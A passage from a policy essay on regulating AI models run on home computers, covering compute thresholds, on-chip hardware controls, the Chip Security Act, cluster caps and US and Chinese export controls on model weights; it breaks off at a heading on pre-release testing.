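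Distillation gives a model some of the benefit of a stronger model's training without adding that training to its compute total. The state laws count the compute a developer uses on its own model and don't mention the compute used to train a model it learned from. Even counting the compute used to generate the stronger model's answers would add little. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could write a trillion tokens of training material with 2 × 10^23 operations, which is 2% of the EU's threshold.

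The last gap is inference, which Ansari finds that the AI Act, the 2023 order and the UK's voluntary code all leave out. He suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. His example is illustrative and probably overstates the saving. By the estimate that Ord cites, making up for a hundredfold cut in training would take between 100 and about 15,000 times as much inference, and extra inference often stops helping well before that.

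### Copies already in circulation

All these duties fall on developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. The same is true of a person running a downloaded model at home. If the European Commission decided next year that a model published this year posed systemic risk, the model's developer would have to assess and reduce the risk, but could not change or recall the copies on other people's computers.

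The revenue test can also exempt companies that publish the best open weights from the fuller duties. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold. Even if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations in 2026, California would have required only the short report, incident reports and honest statements about risk, not a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California would have trouble enforcing even those requirements against a company in Beijing.

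### Thresholds as a first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she calls them shortsighted because they ignore improvements made when a model is in use and assume a steady relationship between training compute and capability. She argues that the link between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

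She is right about comparisons across time, as GPT-5 and the small Qwen model show. But among models from the same time, especially those a single developer trained in similar ways, the larger training run usually produces the better model. A compute threshold can therefore identify this year's most capable models reasonably well but still be a poor guide to which of next year's will be as capable.

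Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds for a more limited purpose, as an easy first filter for choosing which models to test more closely. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and they want regulators to decide what precautions a model needs from those tests rather than from compute alone. Ansari similarly calls thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient as a system of regulation.

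Using the threshold as a filter to decide which models must be tested is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model loses only some time and money on tests. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about small models, because nobody has to test a model that the filter misses.

Thresholds that cover only the largest models can still help indirectly with personal devices. If dangerous capabilities appear first in those models, testing them gives governments warning of what people will be able to run at home, perhaps eight months to a year later. The state laws support this to some extent by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But the warning is useful only if somebody prepares during those months, which no compute threshold requires.

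### Updating, testing or regulating the developer

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold, which a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya describes as "initial", but provides no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the threshold itself.

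The threshold would have to rise by a factor of about 4.6 a year to keep up with the largest training runs, but fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year to keep covering the same capability as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years would be 2 × 10^27 under the first policy and between 10^24 and 10^25 under the second. Under the AI Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, but better algorithms are also listed as a reason to change it, so the Act does not settle which policy to follow.

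Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would cover hundreds of models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 that had probably exceeded that level by May 2025. Light duties might be manageable for that many models, and the EU already imposes some at that level, but full safety evaluations would not be. A lower threshold for one dangerous field, like the 2023 order's limit for models trained on biological data, would cover fewer models, but it would miss a general-purpose model that had learned the same biology from ordinary text.

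Capability tests would measure what lawmakers care about. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model based on benchmarks, and the criteria artificialintelligenceact.eu lists for its decisions include training data quality as well as compute. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that runs on a gaming card and trails the frontier by eight months doesn't meet that definition, even if it can do something dangerous. The Commission could still designate it for equivalent impact, but that would be easier to justify once many people were using it.

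Tests also take time and skill, and developers can prepare for them. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, so someone has to choose which to test, and compute is one of the few things that can guide that choice beforehand. Open-weight models also have to be tested before publication. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 only after anyone could download it, so their results were useful to defenders but came too late to affect the release.

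The remaining option is to regulate developers instead of individual models, as New York's original law partly did. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The legislature replaced this with the revenue test. Neither state now regulates a company for its size alone, because a company must first train a model above 10^26 operations, and the duties mostly concern such models.

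A law covering everything a large developer publishes would apply to small models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose training runs are far below any threshold. This approach would suit the current market, because well-funded companies make nearly all the best models for personal devices. Spending on computing would be a better test of a developer's size than revenue, since a company like Z.ai can raise billions from investors while selling very little. The law would still miss a small group that fine-tuned somebody else's model, and an American or European law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company with no business there.

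## Extending hardware control to personal devices

None of the laws on training compute applies to a person who runs a downloaded model at home. A government could try to control that person's hardware instead, either by restricting sales of capable graphics cards or by having manufacturers build controls into the chips. Export rules already cover the fastest gaming cards. Built-in controls partly exist for data-centre chips, but few people have worked out how they would apply to a home computer.

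### Export rules for gaming cards

In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on chip sales to China. The new rule allowed sales of most consumer chips but restricted any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 units or more, including a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total of 5,285 units, a third of an H100's.

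About ten weeks later, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card for China that came in just under the limit. It kept the original's 24 GB of memory and its memory bandwidth, so the two cards were almost equivalent for running a model at home. A rule aimed at home use would have to limit memory. In August 2025, Nvidia cut the memory of its Chinese version of the RTX 5090 from 32 GB to 24 GB, but that is still enough to run Qwen3.8 27B.

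The rule makes more sense as a measure against improvised data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and linked them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Gaming cards can be cheaper than data-centre chips, and buyers may also use them to avoid export controls.

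Gaming cards still seem to fall into the restricted category. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a bill text from June, covers that category but exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres. The exemption would have little purpose if the category contained only data-centre chips. But an export rule restricts only which countries a card may go to. Americans and Europeans can buy as many as they can afford and run whatever they like on them.

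### How on-chip mechanisms would work

On-chip mechanisms would let a regulator get information about a chip, or limit it, after it is sold. O'Gara and colleagues' report came out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Ansari later rated twenty hardware-level measures as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Both works were written with the large chips used for frontier AI in mind.

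A *location check* relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light,

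distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

*Attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about its own condition. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, then uses the key to sign a report of what it has loaded. A remote verifier compares the report with a list of approved configurations. Cloud customers already use attestation to check that the company renting them a chip can't read their data. A regulator would want to know more, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test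 or kept a training run below a limit, and Ansari says attestation of this kind still needs research.

*Metering* means counting a chip's operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari thinks they would be the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. In a more secure design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

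An *expiring licence* adds a penalty when the allowance runs out. The chip stops working or slows down, to 1% of its normal speed in one proposed scheme, unless it gets a new licence signed by a regulator. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensing parts of a chip is commercially possible, but that product did not have to withstand a hostile government.

*FlexHEG*, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, would combine several of these functions. A second processor in a sealed enclosure would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and check every instruction and data transfer against a set of rules. If somebody broke the seal, it would erase its secret keys or blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has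 published an estimate of how much FlexHEG would slow the chip.

| Mechanism | State for data-centre chips | Main difficulty on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Demonstrated on H100s | Shows where a card is, and nothing about its use |
| Attestation | On sale for checking a chip's identity and software; unfinished for checking AI work | The owner chooses the software |
| Metering | Basic counters exist; secure ones are only proposed | Games use as many operations as models do |
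| Expiring licence | Proposed, with detailed circuit designs | Cards already sold don't need one |
| FlexHEG | Proposed | Nobody inspects the seal |

Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began now, the chips would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034.

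### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location verification, the simplest of these measures. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required every covered chip to support location verification before it could be exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*.

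By June the text was looser. Exporters could satisfy it with a location check, regular audits at the customer's site, or a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips were accounted for. It would not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, location locks or physical changes to chips. The department would have a year to issue its final rule and could waive the requirements if foreign chips without such controls were hurting American competitiveness.

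The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

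Nvidia has moved faster than lawmakers. In December 2025 it introduced optional monitoring software for data-centre owners and said that its graphics processors contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person but has announced no penalties. Nvidia's list of supported hardware includes three generations of data-centre chips and no gaming cards.

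None of this will affect home computers. The June text exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as every chip inside the United States. Even if Congress removed both exemptions, it would learn only whether a gaming card had been smuggled.

### Why home computers are harder

Graphics cards that people already own would lack any new control mechanism. Old cards remain in use for a long time, as the high price of a used RTX 3090 suggests. Data centre owners eventually replace old chips because electricity and space are expensive. Hobbyists have much less reason to do so, particularly if new cards come with restrictions. Developers also keep releasing better models that run on old cards.

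The owner also has physical possession of the card. Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to reveal tampering to an inspector, as the seals used in nuclear inspections do, and doesn't have to be impossible to break into. This standard is sensible for a few thousand data centres, but it fails in private homes, which no inspector will visit. A manufacturer would have to make each card resist an owner with unlimited time, and a method that one skilled person discovered might work on every card of the same design.

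Nvidia has already tried to prevent one use of its gaming cards, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't get any. That February Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, but by March the limiter had failed for some owners. Nvidia put a stronger version on other cards from May 2021. By May 2022 miners had defeated that version too, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining.

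That limiter had unusually good conditions. Nvidia designed both the chip and its software, wanted the limiter to work, and had to recognise only one well-known calculation that ran unchanged for months at a time. A limiter for AI would have to recognise language models that vary in size and design, with new ones released every week. But Nvidia's limiter was a cheap addition to an ordinary product, so its failure doesn't prove that dedicated security hardware would fail as quickly. The strengthened version also held for about a year, longer than the lag between open and closed models. If new cards could delay misuse by a year, some defenders would welcome the extra time, though people with older cards would be unaffected.

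The most fundamental problem is deciding what the chip should stop. A meter that counts operations can't identify a dangerous answer, because producing one takes so few. A model with 27 billion parameters performs about 54 billion operations for each token it writes, so a 10,000-token answer takes 5.4 × 10^14 operations, which an RTX 5090 at full speed performs in under three seconds. A limit low enough to prevent that answer would also prevent an evening of gaming. A meter could detect a very long training run, but one RTX 5090 would need almost 40 years to reach even 10^23 operations, the EU's lower threshold.

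Recognising the type of work is more promising, at least in data centres. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. On home devices, false alarms would be a serious problem even if nobody disguised anything. If a similar classifier wrongly flagged 5% of a million innocent owners, officials would have 50,000 cases to investigate.

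A regulator worried about personal devices would need to separate harmful inference from harmless inference, which is much harder than separating training from other work. Mozilla's engineers had a model search Firefox for flaws so that they could fix them. A criminal would ask for the same search in order to exploit the flaws, and a chip would perform much the same arithmetic for both.

Ansari's companion study of controls on inference leaves home use out of its ratings and treats it as a gap in coverage. Fifteen of its twenty controls build on technology already in commercial use, but they depend on the cooperation of the "deployer", the company that runs the model for its customers. At home, the user is also the deployer and may have fine-tuned the model as well, so there is no separate company whose cooperation the controls can rely on.

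### Privacy and the power to switch off

A hardware mechanism would have to read a request to detect whether it was harmful. People ask models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and some run a model at home because they don't want a company to see their questions. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

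Proponents of hardware control mainly answer privacy objections by saying that a chip can be designed to report very little. It could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. The FlexHEG proposal also recommends open-source security processors, so that outsiders could check how the monitoring works. This answer is fairly good for data centres, but it doesn't work for personal devices, because the facts a chip can report without invading anyone's privacy, such as its location or its total number of operations, reveal almost nothing about misuse by one person. A report that did reveal misuse would have to include what the person asked.

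Whoever renews the licences can also turn machines off, and an error or a successful attack on the licensing system could disable computers that people need for work. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote shutdown, since many countries would refuse to give a foreign power that leverage. Some designers would therefore require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. Nobody has worked out in detail which governments would belong to the group, or what would happen if one didn't respond.

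Gomes defends hardware controls from the point of view of poorer countries. Most of these countries cannot train their own advanced models, so they would have to depend on a few foreign cloud companies if richer countries restricted open weights. He would rather let the weights circulate and cap the computing available to any workload that a chip can't attest to, under an international body like the nuclear inspectorate. But a cap on computing has the same arithmetic problem as a meter, and he acknowledges that the transition would have to solve problems with old hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties.

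### Graphics cards that refuse uncertified models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum essay, proposes that graphics processors load only models with a safety certificate, rather than judge individual requests. It compares these certificates to the ones websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. An authority would certify models, and Nvidia would build the check into CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on its chips. New graphics cards tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so the check would spread as people replaced their hardware.

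The author raises most of the difficulties himself. It is unclear who would issue the certificates, and nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe. He suggests instead certifying that a model is the one its developer published, which would block versions fine-tuned to remove refusals. Since this would also block researchers and hobbyists, he would apply the rule only to very capable models. He doubts that Nvidia would want to restrict what its customers can run, and considers incentives a bigger obstacle than technology.

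One commenter would put the check into the chip itself, as Apple does to stop its devices from running software it hasn't approved. According to this commenter, nobody has published a way around the restriction on a recent iPhone with up-to-date software. The example shows that a company can lock a consumer device quite firmly if it designs the whole machine for that purpose. The commenter also passes on an expert's view that Nvidia's attestation has probably had little testing and may well contain a flaw.

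Certifying the original version would not accomplish much, however. Even the official GLM-5.3 did not refuse any attacks in Irregular's tests, and a card that accepted only unaltered models would have run it. The check would also hinder ordinary users. Most people who run a large model at home use a quantised copy, often one made by a volunteer, and quantisation changes nearly every number in the file. The authority would have to certify each copy separately or block most home use.

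Exempting less capable models brings back the problem of recognition, because a card can't determine how capable a model is from its weights. It could measure the model's size, but size is a poor guide now that small models outscore much larger, older ones. A rule for Nvidia's software would also leave out Apple's computers, AMD's cards and ordinary processors, all of which can run models. The proposal might stop casual users from downloading a model with its safeguards removed, but it would do little against someone prepared to buy a different machine.

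### Capping clusters and leaving single machines alone

Other proposals would limit how many chips may work together, without trying to control single devices. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips so that each chip communicates only with authorised partners. A regulator could then verify the size of a cluster and limit it if the danger justified doing so. Small training runs and ordinary use would continue as before.

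An older idea is to slow the connections between chips. One proposal, which arose from a BIS request for comments, would let a chip exchange no more than 1 gigabyte a second with chips outside its approved group. Ansari rates such limits on chips as speculative. They may also come too late, because companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, most of which are slower than the proposed limit.

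A law can cap the number of chips without changing how they are made. In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that does this to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth roughly $500,000 at the time, would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor its use.

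A home user would be far below the draft's limit of 16 H100s, since it takes about 75 RTX 5090s to match that in 16-bit speed. The draft would also leave people free to misuse the models they already have, because 16 H100s have enough memory for three copies of GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. The draft is meant to stop more capable models from being built, and one gaming card hardly matters for that as long as training stays expensive.

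That condition is why they also want to limit research. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 30% of their maximum speed complete about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. A capability that takes 10^25 operations to train today needs 67 times as many. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in just under four years an unregistered cluster could train a model with that capability by running for a year. If it falls tenfold a year, the wait would be less than two years. If a ban on research slowed the fall to 1.5 times a year, the wait would be more than ten years. Governments could lower the cap instead, but they would soon have to register small offices and eventually gaming computers.

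The draft therefore prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover better methods for training on scattered computers or consumer hardware. Peter Barnett, a co-author, regards algorithmic progress as nearly irreversible, so he would expect a government to have nothing left to control if it waited until home training was practical.

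Restricting research that makes training more efficient spares the owners of home computers and puts the burden on researchers, who are far fewer. It is still a severe restriction, because much of that research also makes AI more useful and lets universities take part. It would also be harder to enforce than a cap on clusters. A few people can develop a better algorithm on a small number of chips, so governments would have to rely on measures such as whistleblowing and interviews with researchers. If they missed one group and it published its method, the method would spread as easily as a file of weights. The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

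## Controlling the release of weights instead of the hardware

A government that can't supervise millions of home computers could instead regulate which models reach them. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model, change it or keep it private. The United States has twice imposed and then withdrawn export controls on AI models. China proposed controls in October 2026, but they would allow most open-weight releases.

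### Whether anyone can recall published weights

The critics' first premise is that nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes it, and the number of copies supports them. In July, a Chinese official said that China's open-source AI models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). The number of lasting copies may be much smaller, because a company's servers may download one file thousands of times and the official had an interest in a large number. But if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would still be 10 million copies.

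The copies also differ from one another. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) describes a growing number of hobbyists and small groups who repackage, quantise and adapt other people's models. One popular model can therefore exist as many different files under different names, and an order to remove the original would not cover most of them.

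In 2023, Meta tried to control the release of its first Llama model by giving the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept spreading.

However, most people get their models from a few places. Hugging Face hosts millions of them, and many home users run them with llama.cpp or a program built on it. A government with authority over Hugging Face could order it to delete a model, and could also forbid cloud companies from running that model for customers. Businesses would mostly comply. Some attackers would also lose a convenient service. For example, Epoch AI's researchers relied on hosting companies to run GLM-5.3 against Firefox, and those companies could have refused. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026)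 accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Pressure on the hubs works worst for models that fit on personal devices. Downloading Kimi K3's 1,400 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 31 hours, and few volunteers have the space to store and share it. A 27-billion-parameter model of about 14 GB downloads in 19 minutes at that speed. The software that runs these models is no easier to control, because llama.cpp is open source and an installed copy works offline.

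The premise therefore holds for anyone willing to spend an afternoon looking for a model. Action against the hubs could still keep a dangerous model away from casual users and companies that want to obey the law.

### American export controls on models

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as in the 2023 executive order. As Gomes explains, the rule exempted any model whose weights were public.

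The exemption made sense, since there is little point in requiring a license to export a file that anyone abroad can download. But it also let developers escape the rule altogether by publishing their weights, which is the riskier choice. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The second attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic immediately switched off both models for all customers worldwide because, according to Khawam, it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* describes this as the first time the American government had treated a frontier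 model itself, rather than the chips it depends on, as a controlled item. The government later removed the controls.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the directive. If officials had decided that GLM-5.2 was dangerous, they could not have had it switched off in the same way, because people could run it without going through a company. For a government worried about misuse, being able to shut off access is an advantage of closed models. But the directive also harmed customers who had done nothing wrong, and it gave foreign governments and companies a good reason to prefer a model that the US government cannot disable.

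### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so Beijing's decisions affect home users more than Washington's do. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models (The Wire China, 2026). The strictest option was barring public release. Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, though he called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

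In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing model weights, so it must have found the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open weights bring Chinese companies attention, investors and skilled staff, and ease their shortage of chips. Webster doubts that dissidents with open models would worry the government much, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a threat of hacking against China's own interests could change its mind.

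On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. For large models, the draft would require an export licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that meets one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines in detail:

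- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The third test is very loose. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives.

Other entries restrict technology based on what it can do. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. It would require a licence for AI tools that perform above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities.

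For open-weight models, the exemptions matter more than the limits. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (Akin, 2026) explains that listed AI technology would not need a licence if it were already in the public domain, for instance through an open-source release. A developer publishing a restricted model for the first time could get a licence automatically, and the ministry told reporters that clearance would basically come upon filing. Alex Colville, an Australian analyst, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice (quoted in Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

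The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, still described the controls as a proposal. However, one part took effect on 16 October, and exporters must now register with the ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk takes as a possible reference to open-source releases.

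If the final version resembles the draft, officials will have a list of the most important releases and a licence that is granted automatically at first but that they could later refuse. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly argues that Beijing is allowing open releases to continue while making clear that it can stop them.

### The models that the draft would miss

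The two numerical limits exclude practically every model that runs on a personal device. A model at the limit of two trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at 4 bits per parameter, twice the memory of the largest shared-memory desktops. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes new laptops with 128 GB of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters, a seventeenth of the limit. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training compute limit of 10^26 operations by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that.

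| Chinese model | Parameters | Personal device that can hold it at 4 bits | Over either numerical limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | None | Yes, on parameters |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | None | No |
| GLM-5.2 | About 750 billion | Desktop with 512 GB | No |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | Gaming card | No |

The draft would also exempt Kimi K3, because it is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

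A small model could still meet the top-ten test. Qwen3.8 27B is well below the best models overall, but it might rank highly for training efficiency or for the number of requests it receives. Even then, it might be excluded, because the ministry said that using a restricted model through "lightweight on-device deployment" would not count as exporting it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns that the ministry has not defined the phrase and that companies should not rely on an "on-device" label. It says that sending a compressed or distilled model to a customer's device may differ legally from handing over the complete weights.

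This would make distillation an easy way around the numerical limits. Alibaba could keep a 2.4-trillion-parameter model private, train a 27-billion-parameter model on its answers, and publish the smaller one.

The draft leaves out small models partly because it is not aimed mainly at misuse at home. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, and a small model that trails the frontier by eight months contains few valuable secrets. The ministry has said that it will take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, according to the transcript in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A rule against a fixed danger would instead have to keep old capabilities on the list even as they get cheaper.

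The entry on malicious code is more promising because it depends on what a technology can do, and because the technologies it covers are prohibited, while the automatic licences apply only to restricted ones. It is unclear whether officials would apply the entry to general-purpose models, but if they did, they could stop the release of a small model that was good at hacking. They would have to act before the release, because the exemption for published technology also covers this entry.

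Chinese companies have already changed what they publish. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may not be the only cause, because Alibaba had withheld some large models before, and security researchers at CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

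How much protection this gives depends on how the companies did it. If they trained the models to refuse hacking requests, users can remove the refusals with little computing. If they left material on hacking out of the training data, a user would have to find such material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and computing. Either way, GLM-5.3 remains available to anyone who wants a model that is good at hacking.

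### The dispute over open weights in 2026

American officials were arguing over Chinese open-weight models well before the draft appeared. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reported in August that the government was considering limiting American companies' access to them. An article in Just Security (2026) gives the security case. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found that the models had serious vulnerabilities and a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

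These findings give banks and hospitals good reason to be careful about which model they install. They are weaker evidence that a ban would reduce misuse, because criminals can ignore the ban and can also remove the refusals from American open-weight models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants the United States to compete by publishing better models of its own.

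The technology industry mostly took Khanna's side. Nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed a letter opposing new restrictions on open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. In the copy Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the signatories argue that open models lower prices through competition, let customers keep control of their data and avoid tying them to one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of the weights after release. They also compare open weights to the shared software on which earlier American companies built their businesses (Microsoft, 2026).

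Control over data is the strongest of these arguments. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI had the conversations because the model ran on its servers. A law firm or clinic that runs its own model does not leave such a record with another company.

Many of the signatories also stand to gain. As the Hindustan Times observes, Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a few laboratories run everything. That doesn't make the letter wrong, but the benefits it describes come from models used for ordinary business. A rule that blocked the release of only those models shown to be able to help with, say, a pathogen would preserve nearly all of those benefits.

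Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects a ban on open weights and calls unrestricted models a public good, according to the Hindustan Times. He prefers chip controls, mandatory safety testing and action against companies that distil other developers' models. These measures can only take effect before a model is published. The newspaper objects that they favour whoever already owns the computing power. Anthropic owns a lot of it and sells closed models that compete with free ones. Mandatory tests also take up a larger share of a small laboratory's budget than of Google's, though a government could pay for the tests or exempt models that are clearly no more capable than those already available.

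Countries without large AI companies have a different worry, which is that a foreign government could cut off their access to AI. The Hindustan Times argues that open weights free them from a supplier whose government can do this overnight, as the June directive had just shown. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* counters that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically only replace one dependency with another. They would indeed still rely on Chinese developers for future versions and be exposed to any hidden flaws in the current ones. But a downloaded model keeps working after a dispute with China, whereas Europeans might lose access to a service run from California if they had a dispute with the United States.

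Controls on releasing weights also raise concerns about liberty. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that a government which favours closed models could interfere with people's access to information. In the United States, a rule on publishing weights could also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for weights, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. The government can place narrow limits even on protected speech, so a rule against a specific danger would be easier to defend than a general ban on open weights.

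The Lawfare contributor who compares such controls to chip controls objects on practical grounds, suspecting that American restrictions sped up the adoption of Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many AI models, these models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The figures show that developers like cheap Chinese models but not that the restrictions caused the growth, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch between models.

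### Testing models before release

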